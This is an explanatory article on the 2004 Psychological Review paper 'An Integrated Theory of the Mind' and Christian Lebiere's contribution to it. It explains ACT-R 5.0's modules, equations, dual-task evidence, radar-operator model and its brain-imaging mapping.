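# Christian Lebiere and "An Integrated Theory of the Mind" (2004)

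## What is the paper, and what did Lebiere bring to it?

*An Integrated Theory of the Mind* is an article that John Anderson, Daniel Bothell, Michael Byrne, Scott Douglass, Christian Lebiere and Yulin Qin published in *Psychological Review* in 2004. It describes version 5.0 of the cognitive architecture ACT-R ("adaptive control of thought–rational"). A cognitive architecture is a theory of the mind's fixed mechanisms, written as a computer program in which researchers build models of particular tasks. For example, a model of mental arithmetic and a model of a radar operator use the same mechanisms, but researchers give them different knowledge. Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, had been working on the theory and its forerunners for about thirty years. Lebiere, a computer scientist at the same university, had joined the work in 1990.

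### The problem of putting the mind back together

By 2004 psychologists had proposed many separate mental mechanisms. Anderson and colleagues list separate ones for recognising visual objects and for locating them, for facts and for skills, and for language, arithmetic, categories and detecting cheats. They accept that several of these proposals have good evidence behind them, but object that together they give "an image of the mind as a disconnected set of mental specialties". They contrast this with medicine, where a shoulder specialist knows roughly how the shoulder relates to the hand because the whole body can be seen. A psychologist who studies how people sort things into categories has no such view of how that work relates to understanding sentences.

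Anderson, Bothell and colleagues (2004) put this more bluntly in the abstract of their January 2004 manuscript, writing that "so far there has been no successful account of their integration". The printed abstract omits that sentence and opens with ACT-R.

The complaint goes back to Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence who was also at Carnegie Mellon. Newell (1972), in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, commented on a set of symposium papers that he admired individually but could not fit together. In a few minutes he listed 59 phenomena that experimenters were studying. He also listed 24 either-or questions, such as whether the mind works serially or in parallel, that were never settled. Newell thought this was because people can do the same task by different methods, and because theories listed memory stores and operations but left out the control structure,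 which determines what operation comes next. Unless a theory specifies that structure, a theorist can always invent another method to save a favoured account.

Newell suggested three solutions: build models complete enough to perform the experimental task, study one complex task such as chess in full, or write a single program that performs many small tasks and takes in the instructions for each. The production system, a program made of if-then rules, was the only serious candidate he knew for the missing control structure. In his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition* he made the third idea a research agenda for the field and offered an architecture of his own, Soar. Anderson and colleagues quote the core of the book's argument, including the line "It is one mind that minds them all." Newell allowed that the mind has parts, but he held that any piece of behaviour draws on most of them,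 so a theory of one part will go wrong unless another theory explains how the parts work together.

This is a good argument for wanting an integrated theory, but it leaves open whether production rules are the right way to connect the parts. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this by offering ACT-R as an illustration of what such architectures can do "rather than as the final answer". They take up two of the benefits Newell had claimed for unified theories: that such a theory should cope with real-world tasks and make sense of the growing mass of brain-imaging data.

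### Adding 64 and 36

An example in the paper shows what there is to integrate. Someone looking at the numbers 64 and 36 could add them, subtract them or dial them on a telephone. In ACT-R, adding them involves several modules, which are specialised parts of the system that work in parallel. The visual module identifies the digits. The goal module keeps track of the intention to add and the current step in the sum. The declarative module searches long-term memory for facts, and the manual module controls the hand that writes the answer.

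Each module does most of its processing where the other modules cannot access it. It exchanges information with the rules through a buffer, which holds one chunk, a single unit of declarative knowledge such as the fact that 4 + 6 = 10. Lebiere's 1998 doctoral dissertation modelled this kind of arithmetic. Davies (1999) summarizes the dissertation and shows that the model stores such a fact as a record with labelled slots for the first number, the operator, the second number and the result.

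Production rules connect the modules. Each is an if-then rule that matches a pattern in the buffers and changes their contents. In this sum, if the goal is to add a column and the column contains 4 and 6, one rule might request their total from memory. The declarative module searches many memories at once and delivers one chunk, 4 + 6 = 10, to its buffer. Another rule matches that chunk, writes the 0 and carries the 1. More rules add 6, 3 and the carried 1 to complete the answer, 100. Only one rule fires at a time. Rules can respond only to what modules have placed in buffers, a limit that Anderson and colleagues liken to awareness. People are aware of the object they are attending to and the fact they have just recalled, but not of the whole visual field or everything they know.

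A child who has not yet learned that 4 + 6 = 10 has to count. Lebiere's model could also count, and each time it did, it stored the result as a chunk in memory. After enough repetitions, the chunk became strong enough for the model to retrieve it directly instead of counting.

### From HAM to ACT-R 5.0

Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019), in *ACT-R*, a review of the architecture, trace its descent from a simulation of human memory.

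| Version | Date | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| HAM | 1973 | A simulation of memory for facts, by Anderson and Gordon Bower |
| ACT | 1976 | Production rules alongside the memory for facts |
| ACT* | 1983 | A general architecture with goals, in which practice turns a series of steps into a single rule |
| ACT-R | 1993 | New memory and learning equations from "rational analysis" |
| ACT-R 4 | 1998 | More work from outside Anderson's laboratory; models that can do a task on the same screen as human participants |
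| ACT-R 5 | 2001 | Modules for perception and movement; a smaller goal module |
| ACT-R 6 | 2005 | The memory for facts and the rule system set apart as modules; faster software that is easier to extend |
| ACT-R 7 | after the 2015 workshop | A new number for version 6.1 |

The R in ACT-R comes from rational analysis, a method Anderson used around 1990. When several mechanisms could explain the same behaviour, he favoured the one that would serve people best in their actual environment. Memory is the clearest example. A fact that has come up often and recently is likely to be needed again, so a well-designed memory should make it easy to recall.

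The 1998 book by Anderson and Lebiere, *The Atomic Components of Thought*, set out version 4. That version was mainly a theory of thinking. Perception and movement were an optional layer called ACT-R/PM, which Byrne had built largely on EPIC, a rival architecture by David Meyer and David Kieras. Version 5.0 made this layer part of the theory itself and organized the whole system around modules and buffers. It also associated particular buffers with particular regions of the brain and added production compilation, a learning process by Niels Taatgen and Anderson that merges two successive rules into one. Ritter and colleagues say that version 5 split off an imaginal module, which holds the current picture of a problem, from the goal module, but in the 2004 paper the imaginal buffer is still "part of the goal buffer".

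Ritter and colleagues also mention that users of ACT-R 6 and 7 typically cite the 2004 paper, which makes it easy to mistake for a description of version 6. The paper presents version 5.0. Version 6 came out the following year, but Ritter and colleagues say it had already been presented at the 2002 ACT-R summer school, citing Lebiere's talk "The Future of ACT-R".

### Lebiere's route to the paper

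Lebiere came to psychology from neural networks. He took a first degree in computer science at the University of Liège in Belgium, then a master's degree and doctorate at Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science, according to his biography in the International Conference on Cognitive Modeling's organising committee listing, ICCM (2000). As a graduate student he helped to develop Cascade-Correlation, a learning algorithm that builds a neural network one unit at a time instead of fixing its size in advance, as was usual. ML Anthology's index page *Lebiere, Christian* lists the paper on the algorithm under the 1989 NeurIPS conference. By 2000, according to the biography, the algorithm had been used in hundreds of scientific, technical and commercial applications.

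His early publications on ACT-R continue from there. ICCM's list of his work includes a 1993 paper with Anderson that implements the production system as a neural network, and a 1994 paper with Anderson and Lynne Reder on how to make the system commit errors. Ritter and colleagues describe version 4 of ACT-R as heavily influenced by connectionism, which explains the mind through neural networks. Lebiere may be the source of that influence, since the dates and the subject fit, but their review does not name him as such.

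He also helped build a community of users for the theory. When the 1993 version came out with usable software, Lebiere insisted that the theory would succeed only if it gathered a critical mass of users, and that they had to meet in person. The first ACT-R summer school and workshop followed in 1994, and the 1998 book grew out of the community that formed around these meetings. This community matters for the 2004 paper because its members had built the models that provide much of the paper's evidence.

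Of Lebiere's own work, his dissertation comes closest to the theme of the later paper. Davies reports that earlier simulations of arithmetic made fresh assumptions about what a child knew at each age and could adjust their parameters each time, so nobody could tell how the pieces fitted together. Lebiere instead simulated twenty years of continuous practice, with about 2,000 additions and 2,000 multiplications a year, using a single set of parameters throughout. The model reproduced several known effects, including the greater difficulty of problems with large numbers. It could also store a wrong answer and later recall it as if it were a fact. Some of its predictions failed. For example, it predicted fewer errors on sums with nearly equal numbers, such as 6 + 7, than on neighbouring sums, but the human data showed no such pattern. "An Integrated Theory of the Mind" does not cite the dissertation,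 though both express distrust of parameters that modellers reset for every task.

### What can be traced to him in the 2004 paper

They do cite three of his earlier works. One is the 1998 book, as the standard statement of the theory. Another is a 1998 study of memory for lists, by Anderson, Bothell, Lebiere and Michael Matessa, which supplied a constraint that the 2004 paper puts to use. ACT-R gives every chunk an activation, a quantity that determines how likely and how fast the system is to retrieve it. Two numbers translate activation into behaviour. The threshold, τ, is the activation a chunk needs if the system is to retrieve it at all, and the latency factor, *F*, sets how long retrieval takes. Both had varied widely from one model to the next. The list-memory study found that they vary together:

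*F* = 0.35*e*^τ

Retrieval time is *Fe*^(−*A*), where *A* is the chunk's activation. For a chunk that only just reaches the threshold, *A* equals τ, the exponentials cancel, and retrieval takes about 0.35 seconds whatever the task. Estimating the threshold therefore also fixes the latency factor, *F*. In the paper's largest behavioural test, a simulated radar operator's job, the model has a threshold of 1.0, chosen to fit the data, and *F* = 1.0, taken from the constraint. Retrieval at threshold then takes 0.368 seconds, and the whole model has two fitted parameters instead of three. This is a real gain because the paper's aim is to predict data and not merely fit them, but four people share the credit for it.

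The third work is a model of sequence learning by Lebiere and Dieter Wallach, which the paper cites as an application of ACT-R to implicit memory, which affects behaviour without conscious recall. In the paper's brief account, explicit memories are chunks that a person can retrieve and inspect, while implicit effects come from the activation processes that make some chunks easier to retrieve than others. Lebiere had written on the same distinction with Wallach and Taatgen in 1998, so it is plausible that he contributed to this account. Other mechanisms that Ritter and colleagues credit to him, alone or with co-authors, play no part in the 2004 paper. They include partial matching, which lets the system retrieve a chunk that fits a request imperfectly, and blending, which combines several memories into one answer.

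Much of the rest comes from other people's work. The modules for perception and movement come from Byrne's work with Anderson, which drew on EPIC. Qin was first author on the brain-imaging study used in the paper's second long example, and Anderson led the earlier study that supplied the method of prediction. Douglass had co-written an account of how people learn the radar task and developed the eye-tracking software for the experiment.

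"An Integrated Theory of the Mind" does not state who did what. Lebiere is fifth of six authors, but the names are in alphabetical order, so his position does not indicate how much he contributed. An earlier draft (Anderson, Bothell, et al., 2003), with a title page dated September 2002, has only four authors: Anderson, Bothell, Byrne and Lebiere. Its opening example is Dario Salvucci's model of drivers dialing a mobile phone. By January 2004 that example was gone, the radar task and the algebra study were the two main demonstrations, and Douglass and Qin had joined. Lebiere was therefore in the group that framed the argument about integration before the paper had its final evidence.

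Lebiere was also presenting the same picture of the mind on his own at the time. His short conference abstract *ACT-R* (2002) describes cognition as the interaction of production rules, chunks and independent modules for dealing with the outside world. He and Anderson also wrote about how to judge such a theory in *The Newell Test for a theory of cognition* (2003). Both that paper and the 2004 one list him at Carnegie Mellon's Human-Computer Interaction Institute. Neither he nor Anderson seems to have published an account of how they divided the work on the 2004 paper. *Christian Lebiere* (2024), a speaker biography on the website of UQAM, a Montreal university, calls him "the co-developer" of Cascade-Correlation but says only that he "has participated in the development" of ACT-R.

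## How do separate modules produce one course of thought?

ACT-R's modules work in parallel, but the architecture produces a single course of behaviour by repeating a short cycle in which one rule matches the buffers, fires and changes them. Anderson and colleagues assume that each cycle takes about 50 milliseconds, and note that the architectures Soar, EPIC and 3CAPS had settled on the same minimum. However, Ritter and colleagues give a range of 30 to 300 milliseconds for Soar, so the agreement is only loose.

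### One cycle

Suppose a person is adding 64 and 36, and the fact 4 + 6 = 10 has just reached the retrieval buffer. The goal buffer holds a chunk recording that the task is addition and the current column is the units. The production system compares all its rules with these contents at once. Two rules might match, one that writes down the last digit of the total and one that checks the total by counting. The system fires the one with the higher utility, in this case the writing rule. That rule sends the manual module a command to write a 0 and changes the goal chunk to record the carried 1. The buffers now contain a new pattern, which another rule will match on the next cycle.

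Writing the 0 takes much longer than 50 milliseconds, but the production system can request 6 + 3 from memory while the hand is still moving. The goal chunk keeps the steps in order. The cycle has hardly changed since 2004. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review of the field, still describes a cycle in which rules are matched against the buffers, the matching rules compete, and the winner changes a buffer or sends a request to a module.

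One of the two bottlenecks in this arrangement is that a buffer holds only a single chunk. The visual module, for example, processes the whole visual field in parallel, so it finds one green object among blue ones equally fast no matter how many blue ones there are. But to identify an object, it has to shift attention to that object and deliver one chunk. That takes 85 milliseconds plus two rule firings, or 185 milliseconds in all.

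The other bottleneck is that only one rule fires per cycle, whereas EPIC and Soar fire rules in parallel. ACT-R's one-rule limit fits the psychologist Harold Pashler's argument that people can select only one response at a time. It is the riskier of the two assumptions, because with practice people can apparently do two things at once without doing either one worse.

### Doing two tasks at once

The best-known case comes from *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing* (2001), by Schumacher, Seymour, Glass and colleagues. Participants pressed one of three keys to show where a circle had appeared, and said "one", "two" or "three" to a low, middle or high tone. After training, the circle task took 279 milliseconds on its own and the tone task took 445. When the circle and tone came together, the times were 283 and 456. The experimenters, two of whom created EPIC, took the result to mean that practised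 people can select two responses in parallel.

Byrne and Anderson (2001), in *Serial Modules in Parallel*, reproduced it with a model that selects responses one at a time. They attribute this to the two tasks needing the production system at different moments. With the timings that Anderson and his co-workers later used, the model registers the circle's position after 50 milliseconds and the tone after 130. The rule for the circle therefore runs from 50 to 100 milliseconds, and the rule for the tone from 130 to 180. Both rules need the production system at the same time only when a stage runs unusually fast or slow.

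In *Simultaneous dual-task performance reveals parallel response selection after practice* (2002), Hazeltine, Teague and Ivry tried to remove that gap by starting one task slightly before the other and, in some experiments, making the circle task harder so that its response came later. Participants were still almost as fast doing both tasks together as doing each alone. They also responded as fast to three circle-and-tone pairs left out of training as to the six they had practiced, so they had not simply learned one combined response to each pair. Hazeltine and colleagues concluded that the two tasks no longer shared a bottleneck.

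Anderson and colleagues replied in the 2004 paper that practice reduces each task to one rule, so two tasks can delay each other by at most 50 milliseconds. Hazeltine and colleagues had found that a 50-millisecond delay was possible in the worst case, though they thought 20 to 40 milliseconds more likely. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that ACT-R could not predict zero interference. If people showed none, the theory might need direct links between modules that bypass the rules.

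A year later, Anderson, Taatgen and Byrne (2005) gave a fuller answer in *Learning to Achieve Perfect Timesharing*. They calculated the average delay when both tasks reach the production system at the same time on average, the worst case for a bottleneck. They assumed each stimulus takes between 65 and 195 milliseconds to register, with every value equally likely. One task then delays the other only if it arrives less than 50 milliseconds earlier. Averaged over all trials, the delay is 8.4 milliseconds, compared with the roughly 10 milliseconds Hazeltine and colleagues had observed.

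That is close, but the observed delay was 19 milliseconds on the tone task and 1 millisecond on the circle task, while the calculation gives the same delay for both. Anderson, Taatgen and Byrne also doubt their own explanation of why people are slower when the key does not correspond to the circle's position. They acknowledge that the 2004 paper had said ACT-R could not capture these data. They mainly conclude that a theory with such a brief bottleneck is very hard to tell apart from a theory with none. The experiments therefore don't rule out the bottleneck, but they provide little evidence for it.

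Other evidence is also inconclusive. *Localizing practice effects in dual-task performance* reports a study that used a brain potential to time when people finish choosing a response. The simplest explanation of the results was that practice shortens the bottleneck without letting people select responses in parallel. However, participants had been told to put one task first, which may itself have encouraged them to work serially. Hazeltine says on the laboratory web page *Dual-task Inference* that no existing theory accounts for the dual-task costs found across these studies.

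### Which memory comes to mind, and how fast

When a request to declarative memory fits many chunks, activation decides which one comes back. The activation *A* of a chunk is

*A* = *B* + Σ *W*ⱼ*S*ⱼ

*B*, the base-level activation, reflects how useful the chunk has been in the past. The sum reflects how relevant it is now. Each *j* is an element of the current goal, such as a word in a sentence the person is trying to recognise. *W*ⱼ is the attention that element receives, set to 1/*n* when there are *n* elements. *S*ⱼ is the strength of its association with the chunk:

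*S*ⱼ = *S* − ln(fanⱼ)

The fan is the number of facts the person knows about that element, and *S* is a constant, often about 2. The base level depends on past use:

*B* = ln(Σ *t*ₖ^(−*d*))

Here *t*ₖ is the time since the *k*th use of the chunk and *d* is the rate of decay, normally 0.5. A use 100 seconds ago contributes 100^(−0.5), or 0.1, and a use 25 seconds ago contributes 0.2. If these are the chunk's only uses, its base level is ln 0.3, about −1.2. Performance improves with practice because the contributions add up, and forgetting occurs because each contribution fades over time.

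The equation comes from a 1991 study by Anderson and Lael Schooler of how often and how recently items had occurred in the past. They found that the equation tracks the log odds that an item will occur again. In *Understanding ACT-R*, an outsider's tutorial, Whitehill (2013) complains that writers on ACT-R call quantities "log odds" without proving that they are, and that the decay rate changes between sources without explanation. The complaint is fair as far as the mathematics goes, though Anderson and colleagues say that the base-level equation has been the most successful part of the theory.

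Activation is noisy, so a chunk near the threshold τ clears it only some of the time. The probability of retrieving it is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*A* − τ)/*s*))

where *s* is the amount of noise, typically 0.4. A chunk exactly at the threshold has an even chance of retrieval. The time retrieval takes is still *Fe*^(−*A*), where *F* is the latency factor that Lebiere's list-memory study tied to τ.

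The equations are illustrated by the fan effect, in which people recognise a fact about something more slowly the more facts they have learned about it. In an experiment by Peter Pirolli and Anderson, participants spent ten days practising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park." Each person and each place appeared in either one sentence or three. The model gives "hippie", "in" and "park" a weight of 1/3 each. If "hippie" and "park" each appear in three sentences instead of one, the sentence's activation falls by (2/3) ln 3, or about 0.73. This multiplies retrieval time by *e*^0.73, or about 2.1.

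Regular practice can make up the loss, because the base level grows roughly as 0.5 ln(*n*), where *n* is the number of presentations. A sentence needs about 4.3 times as many presentations to gain 0.73. Consistent with this, by the end of the experiment participants recognised high-fan sentences faster than they had recognised low-fan sentences at the start. The difference between the two shrank in milliseconds but never disappeared, as expected if the ratio between their retrieval times stays constant.

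To compare the model with the data, Anderson and colleagues estimated 597 milliseconds for reading the sentence and pressing a key, and 890 milliseconds for *F*. The correlation between predicted and observed times was .986. The two estimates only stretch and shift the predicted curve, so they cannot improve the correlation. The constant *S* cannot either, because it raises every activation equally. The correlation therefore tests the decay rate and the weight of 1/3, both of which came from earlier work. However, much of the variation in the data comes from people getting faster with practice, and other smooth learning curves would also fit that closely. The model has stronger support from the fact that one equation accounts for both practice and fan.

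### Choosing rules and making new ones

Utility does for rules what activation does for chunks. In the 2004 paper a rule's utility is

*U* = *PG* − *C*

where *P* is the estimated probability that choosing the rule will lead to the goal, *G* is the value of the goal and *C* is the expected cost, usually in time. The system learns *P* by counting successes and failures. Noise in the utilities means that the best rule does not always win. If *t* is the amount of noise, the chance of choosing a particular rule is *e*^(*U*/*t*) divided by the sum of the same expression for all the rules that match.

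Anderson and colleagues apply this to a 1964 experiment in which people guessed which of two buttons would light up, where one lit up on 90% of trials. The model has a rule for each button and one fitted number, *G*/*t* = 2.25. Once it has learned the true probabilities, the rules differ by 0.8 in *P*, and it chooses the better button 86% of the time. Someone who wanted to be right as often as possible would choose that button every time, but people, like the model, often choose an option about as often as it is correct.

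Later versions dropped this utility equation. A user named terry (2009), documenting a version of ACT-R in the Python programming language, lists "the old PG-C learning rule" separately from "the new ACT-R 6 standard learning rule". The course notes *Introduction to ACT R* give both formulas. When a reward arrives, the current rule updates every production that fired recently:

*U* ← *U* + α(*R* − Δ*t* − *U*)

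*R* is the reward, Δ*t* is the time between the firing and the reward, and α is the learning rate, which defaults to 0.2 according to *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* (2025). Suppose a rule with a utility of 0 fires two seconds before a reward of 10. Its utility rises to 1.6, and to 2.88 if the same thing happens again. Each outcome closes a fifth of the gap between the current utility and the reward minus the delay, so behaviour adapts faster to changed circumstances than under the old equation, where the hundredth outcome hardly moved the estimate.

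Liu and Demberg (2026), in *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R*, still use reward learning of this kind, with the same learning rate. The older version also still appears in Ritter and colleagues' 2019 review, which describes rules in terms of success, cost and goal value. According to the course notes, there is "no strong theory or evidence for any particular RL system" (RL is reinforcement learning). The equations for memory have lasted better. In the 2026 review, a chunk's availability and retrieval time both still depend on activation.

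The system also needs to acquire rules, which it does through production compilation. Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with a person who has learned to answer "7" to the word "vanilla". At first, one rule reads the word and starts a memory search for the number paired with it, and another rule types the retrieved answer. Compilation merges them into a single rule that types 7 when "vanilla" appears, without retrieving anything from memory.

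ACT-R cannot merge some pairs of rules. If one rule asks the visual module to read a word and the next acts on what the word is, a merged rule would have to act on a word it had not read, which the authors describe as "hallucinating" it. ACT-R also starts using new rules only gradually. In the 2004 version, a new rule starts with an estimated probability of success of zero. Each time the system rebuilds the rule, the estimate moves 5% of the remaining way towards that of the first of the two original rules, so it takes 14 repetitions to get halfway. Ritter and colleagues contrast this with Soar, which can use a new rule immediately. Taatgen and Lee, in *Production Compilation*, used the same rule-merging mechanism to model people learning a simulated air traffic control task.

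### The radar operator

The paper's main behavioural test, a simplified version of a job on US Navy ships, uses all these parts together. The operator watches a radar screen and identifies unknown aircraft by clicking on each one, checking its speed and altitude or requesting its radar signal, and then entering its identity with function keys whose meanings change between menus. Sixteen people memorised the instructions and then worked through 20 six-minute scenarios over two days. Each scenario had 32 aircraft to identify, and the average number identified rose from 12.1 in the first scenario to 30.4 in the last.

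The model began with the same instructions and had to learn the task from them. General-purpose rules looked up each instruction in memory and carried it out, and production compilation gradually replaced this process with rules specific to the task. Meanwhile, declarative memory stored the positions of the menu items, so the model no longer had to search for them. With either kind of learning switched off, the model improved much less.

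One pair of keystrokes shows where the time goes. After entering the type of aircraft, the operator presses F1 to save. On the model's first attempt the gap between the two keystrokes is 1.738 seconds:

| What the model does | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Fires 17 rules, at 50 each | 850 |
| Searches memory for the position of "save" and fails | 368 |
| Shifts visual attention twice, at 85 each | 170 |
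| Works out what the menu label means | 200 |
| Prepares a keystroke with the other hand | 150 |
| Total | 1,738 |

By the end the gap is 0.300 seconds. The model fires only two rules, so almost no thinking is left, and the remaining time is what a finger needs to return, start moving and strike the key.

The model's times followed the human averages closely in all five stages of the task. The authors fitted only two parameters, the retrieval threshold and the 200 milliseconds for understanding a label. The rest came from defaults, earlier models or EPIC. This makes the radar study much stronger evidence for integration than the fan experiment, because an error in any module would have shown up in the total time.

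The match has limits. The model could not read ordinary English, so where people read that they should find an item in the menu, it received "first find-menu the option at a location". It also remembered its instructions perfectly and instantly, which the participants did not quite do. And 51% of the participants' eye movements went to parts of the screen with no information, or off the screen altogether, where the model never looks. Anderson and colleagues left those out and compared how the remaining looking time was divided between three useful areas. The model matched the participants well on this measure, except that its share of time on the radar display grew too much with practice. So the model captures how people divide their attention while they are attending to the task, but it does not explain the other half of their eye movements.

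Seth Roberts and Pashler argued in 2000 that a good fit of this kind proves little. Anderson and colleagues describe the objection as saying that a modeller who is free to estimate parameters could fit any pattern of data. They deny this, but agree that the best answer would be to stop estimating parameters. They also consider the choice of rules and chunks a hidden parameter, which is why they wanted the model to build its own rules from the instructions.

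The radar study answers much of Roberts and Pashler's criticism, since it estimated two numbers and the model learned most of its task-specific rules. But the researchers chose those two numbers after seeing the data, so the result is partly a fit rather than a pure prediction. The dual-task experiments also give Roberts and Pashler some support. In 2004 Anderson and colleagues thought that ACT-R could not explain the findings of Hazeltine and colleagues, but in 2005 three theorists, two of whom had worked on the earlier paper, showed that it could. If the theory's own developers cannot tell in advance which results it rules out, a later success should count for less.

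A better safeguard is to keep the parameter settings fixed across tasks. Anderson and colleagues (2019), including Lebiere, did this in *Learning Rapid and Precise Skills*, where one model with the same settings simulated how people learn three video games. To do this, they had to add a module to the architecture, the Controller, which learns how to set the control variables for actions.

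## Do the theory's parts correspond to parts of the brain?

The radar model's keystroke times matched the participants', but a model with different inner steps could have produced the same times. Anderson and colleagues were "uncomfortable" with the distance between the behaviour they measured and the goals they attributed to the operator, so they turned to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI tracks brain activity through the BOLD response, a slow change in blood oxygen. They wanted new data to guide the theory and did not expect the scans to prove it correct.

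### Buffers and the cortex

In the paper's diagram of ACT-R 5.0, Lebiere and his coauthors assign regions of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to buffers rather than whole modules. The distinction matters most for memory, because they link the retrieval buffer to the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, low on the side of the frontal lobe, but accept that long-term memory itself depends on the temporal lobes and hippocampus. Activity in the prefrontal region should therefore show when someone is retrieving a fact, not where the brain stores it.

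"An Integrated Theory of the Mind" links the manual buffer to the strips of cortex that control and monitor the hand. It links the two visual buffers, one for the locations of objects and one for their identities, to the brain's "where" and "what" pathways. It assigns the goal buffer to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, high on the frontal lobe. The imaginal buffer is missing from the diagram and appears only in the discussion of brain imaging, which places it in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head.

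The evidence already linked goals to more than one brain region. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, people move a stack of disks from peg to peg, one at a time. To move disk 4 to peg C, a player may first have to move disk 3 to B, which means moving disk 2 to C, which means moving disk 1 to B, so the player has three subgoals to keep in mind. In a 2002 study led by Jon Fincham, participants made one move every 16 seconds in a scanner. Activity rose with the number of subgoals in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, but also in the parietal cortex on both sides and in the premotor cortex.

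Fincham's team found that several regions responded, which is awkward for a theory with one goal buffer. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal region handles general control, the parietal region holds the picture of the problem and the premotor region plans the moves. They also allow that several goal modules may exist. These readings are reasonable, but they arrived at them after seeing which regions responded. Fincham's team had also used an ACT-R model to find the regions, so the result is not an independent test of the mapping.

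### From a busy buffer to a BOLD curve

To test the mapping, a modeller has to turn the activity of a buffer into a predicted scan. The method starts with the response to a single brief event:

*B*(*t*) = *t*^*a* *e*^(−*t*)

Here *t* is the time since the event. The curve rises, peaks at *t* = *a* and then falls. The method assumes that a buffer produces this response at every moment it is busy, and that the responses add up:

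*CB*(*t*) = *M* ∫₀ᵗ *i*(*x*) *B*((*t* − *x*)/*s*) d*x*

The term *i*(*x*) is 1 if the buffer is busy at time *x* and 0 otherwise. For each region, the researchers fit the curve's shape (*a*), time scale (*s*) and height (*M*). For the retrieval region they estimated *a* = 4.167 and *s* = 1.473, so the response peaks about 6.1 seconds (*a* × *s*) after a brief retrieval.

A good fit to a single curve is weak evidence when three free numbers can be adjusted to produce it. But those numbers stay the same for a region in every condition of the experiment, so they cannot change how the conditions compare. The task model fixes those comparisons before anyone looks at the scans. If a buffer is busy for twice as long in one condition as in another, the area under its curve must be twice as large. If it becomes active later, its curve must peak later.

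### Five days of invented algebra

The paper's main imaging example comes from the 2003 study led by Qin. Participants learned an artificial algebra in which circled numbers served as operators. Given ②P③4 ↔ ②5, they had to get P alone on the left. They first moved ③4 to the right, where its operator flipped, leaving ②P ↔ ②5②4. They then removed the operator in front of P by flipping those on the right, which gave P ↔ ③5③4. They solved each problem in their heads and then typed the answer. Problems needed zero, one or two such transformations.

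Participants practised for five days, and the researchers scanned them on the first and last. Anderson and colleagues do not give the number of participants, but their statistics imply eight. The model uses the imaginal buffer for 200 milliseconds each time it encodes or changes part of the equation. It also retrieves facts about which operation to perform and on which terms. Retrieval took an estimated 650 milliseconds on Day 1 and 334 on Day 5, because practice had raised the activation of those facts. The total time that each buffer is busy follows from these figures:

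| Transformations | Imaginal operations | Imaginal time, both days | Retrievals | Retrieval time, Day 1 | Retrieval time, Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.0 s | 0 | 0 s | 0 s |
| 1 | 8 | 1.6 s | 2 | 1.30 s | 0.67 s |
| 2 | 10 | 2.0 s | 5 | 3.25 s | 1.67 s |

So practice should roughly halve the response in the retrieval region but not change the size of the imaginal response. Problems with no transformations should produce no retrieval response, but they should still produce an imaginal response because people have to read the equation. The manual buffer performs the same five key presses every time, so harder problems should only delay its response.

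The researchers tested these predictions in three blocks of the left hemisphere, each about 16 by 16 by 13 millimetres, whose positions they took from earlier studies. All three responded as predicted. The prefrontal response shrank with practice and was absent when there was nothing to transform. The parietal response grew with the number of transformations but barely changed over the five days. The motor response kept its shape and moved earlier or later with the first key press.

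The researchers also compared the whole curves with the data using chi-square, which measures how far the points miss the predictions relative to the noise. The values were 86.85 for the parietal region, 73.18 for the prefrontal and 74.02 for the motor region, each with 69 degrees of freedom (72 observations minus three fitted numbers). None is a statistically significant misfit, but the parietal value is close to the usual 5% cutoff of about 89, and with eight people the test could miss a fairly large error. The contrast between the prefrontal and parietal regions is better evidence. Practice made the whole task faster, yet only one of the two responses shrank, and it was the one the model predicted would shrink. But other theories in which remembering gets easier while the equation stays the same length would probably predict that contrast too.

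### The basal ganglia as a rule system

Anderson and colleagues propose that the cortex holds the buffers and the basal ganglia match and fire the rules. The basal ganglia are a group of structures deep in the brain that receive signals from nearly all of the cortex. In their account, each production cycle runs from the cortex through the basal ganglia and back. The striatum, where the signals enter, recognises the pattern in the buffers. The pallidum selects the rule, and the thalamus, which relays signals back to the cortex, carries out the rule's action.

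In this circuit, cells in the pallidum normally inhibit the thalamus. When the striatum detects a pattern, it inhibits the pallidum cells that represent the matching action. Those cells then stop inhibiting the thalamus, which lets the action go ahead.

The algebra study offered a first look at this proposal, and the scans did not fit it. In the theory, rules fire at a roughly constant rate, even between trials, when participants are presumably thinking about something else, so a trial should not raise activity. But a region around the head of the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, responded clearly on Day 1 and not on Day 5. The number of transformations made no reliable difference to its response.

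Anderson and colleagues say they had no theory of this. They suggest that the caudate may be active while people learn new procedures, perhaps through production compilation, or that the method should take account of how hard a module works as well as how long. Yet a few lines later they list the first guess as a result, writing that the caudate "tracks learning of new procedural skill". The region they measured was also a poor test of the proposal, because it included the caudate, the putamen and some of the pallidum, and so could not have separated matching a rule from selecting one.

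At the end of the paper, Lebiere and his coauthors concede that the idea of all neural processing passing through the basal ganglia is "simply false", because areas of the cortex also connect to each other directly. The anatomy therefore contradicts ACT-R's assumption that modules communicate only through production rules.

Lebiere worked on the repair with Stocco and Anderson. Their 2010 paper, *Conditional Routing of Information to the Cortex*, presents a neural network in which areas of the cortex communicate constantly, but usually too weakly to change what the receiving area holds. The basal ganglia strengthen selected signals. The striatum, part of the basal ganglia, is arranged like a switchboard, with a section for each cortical area. Each section contains groups of cells for the places that area's contents could go.

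Suppose a person has just recalled that 4 + 6 = 10 and needs to write the 0. One type of striatal cell selects the memory area as the source of the information. A second type blocks every destination except the area that controls writing. A third type keeps the other two silent until it detects the right pattern across the cortex, much like the "if" part of a rule. If the selecting signal is too weak, nothing gets through, and if it is too strong, information also reaches the wrong places. Stocco and colleagues use these two imbalances to simulate Parkinson's and Huntington's diseases.

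Besides having direct cortical connections, the network differs from ACT-R in that it can make several transfers at once. Their total complexity is limited because each transfer uses striatal cells. A modeller could add the rule that only one production fires at a time, but nothing in the circuit requires it. The anatomy therefore adds no support for the bottleneck, which the dual-task experiments had left in doubt. In the network, practice first stores a skill in the striatum, and connections within the cortex eventually take it over, whereas in ACT-R compiled rules stay in the production system permanently.

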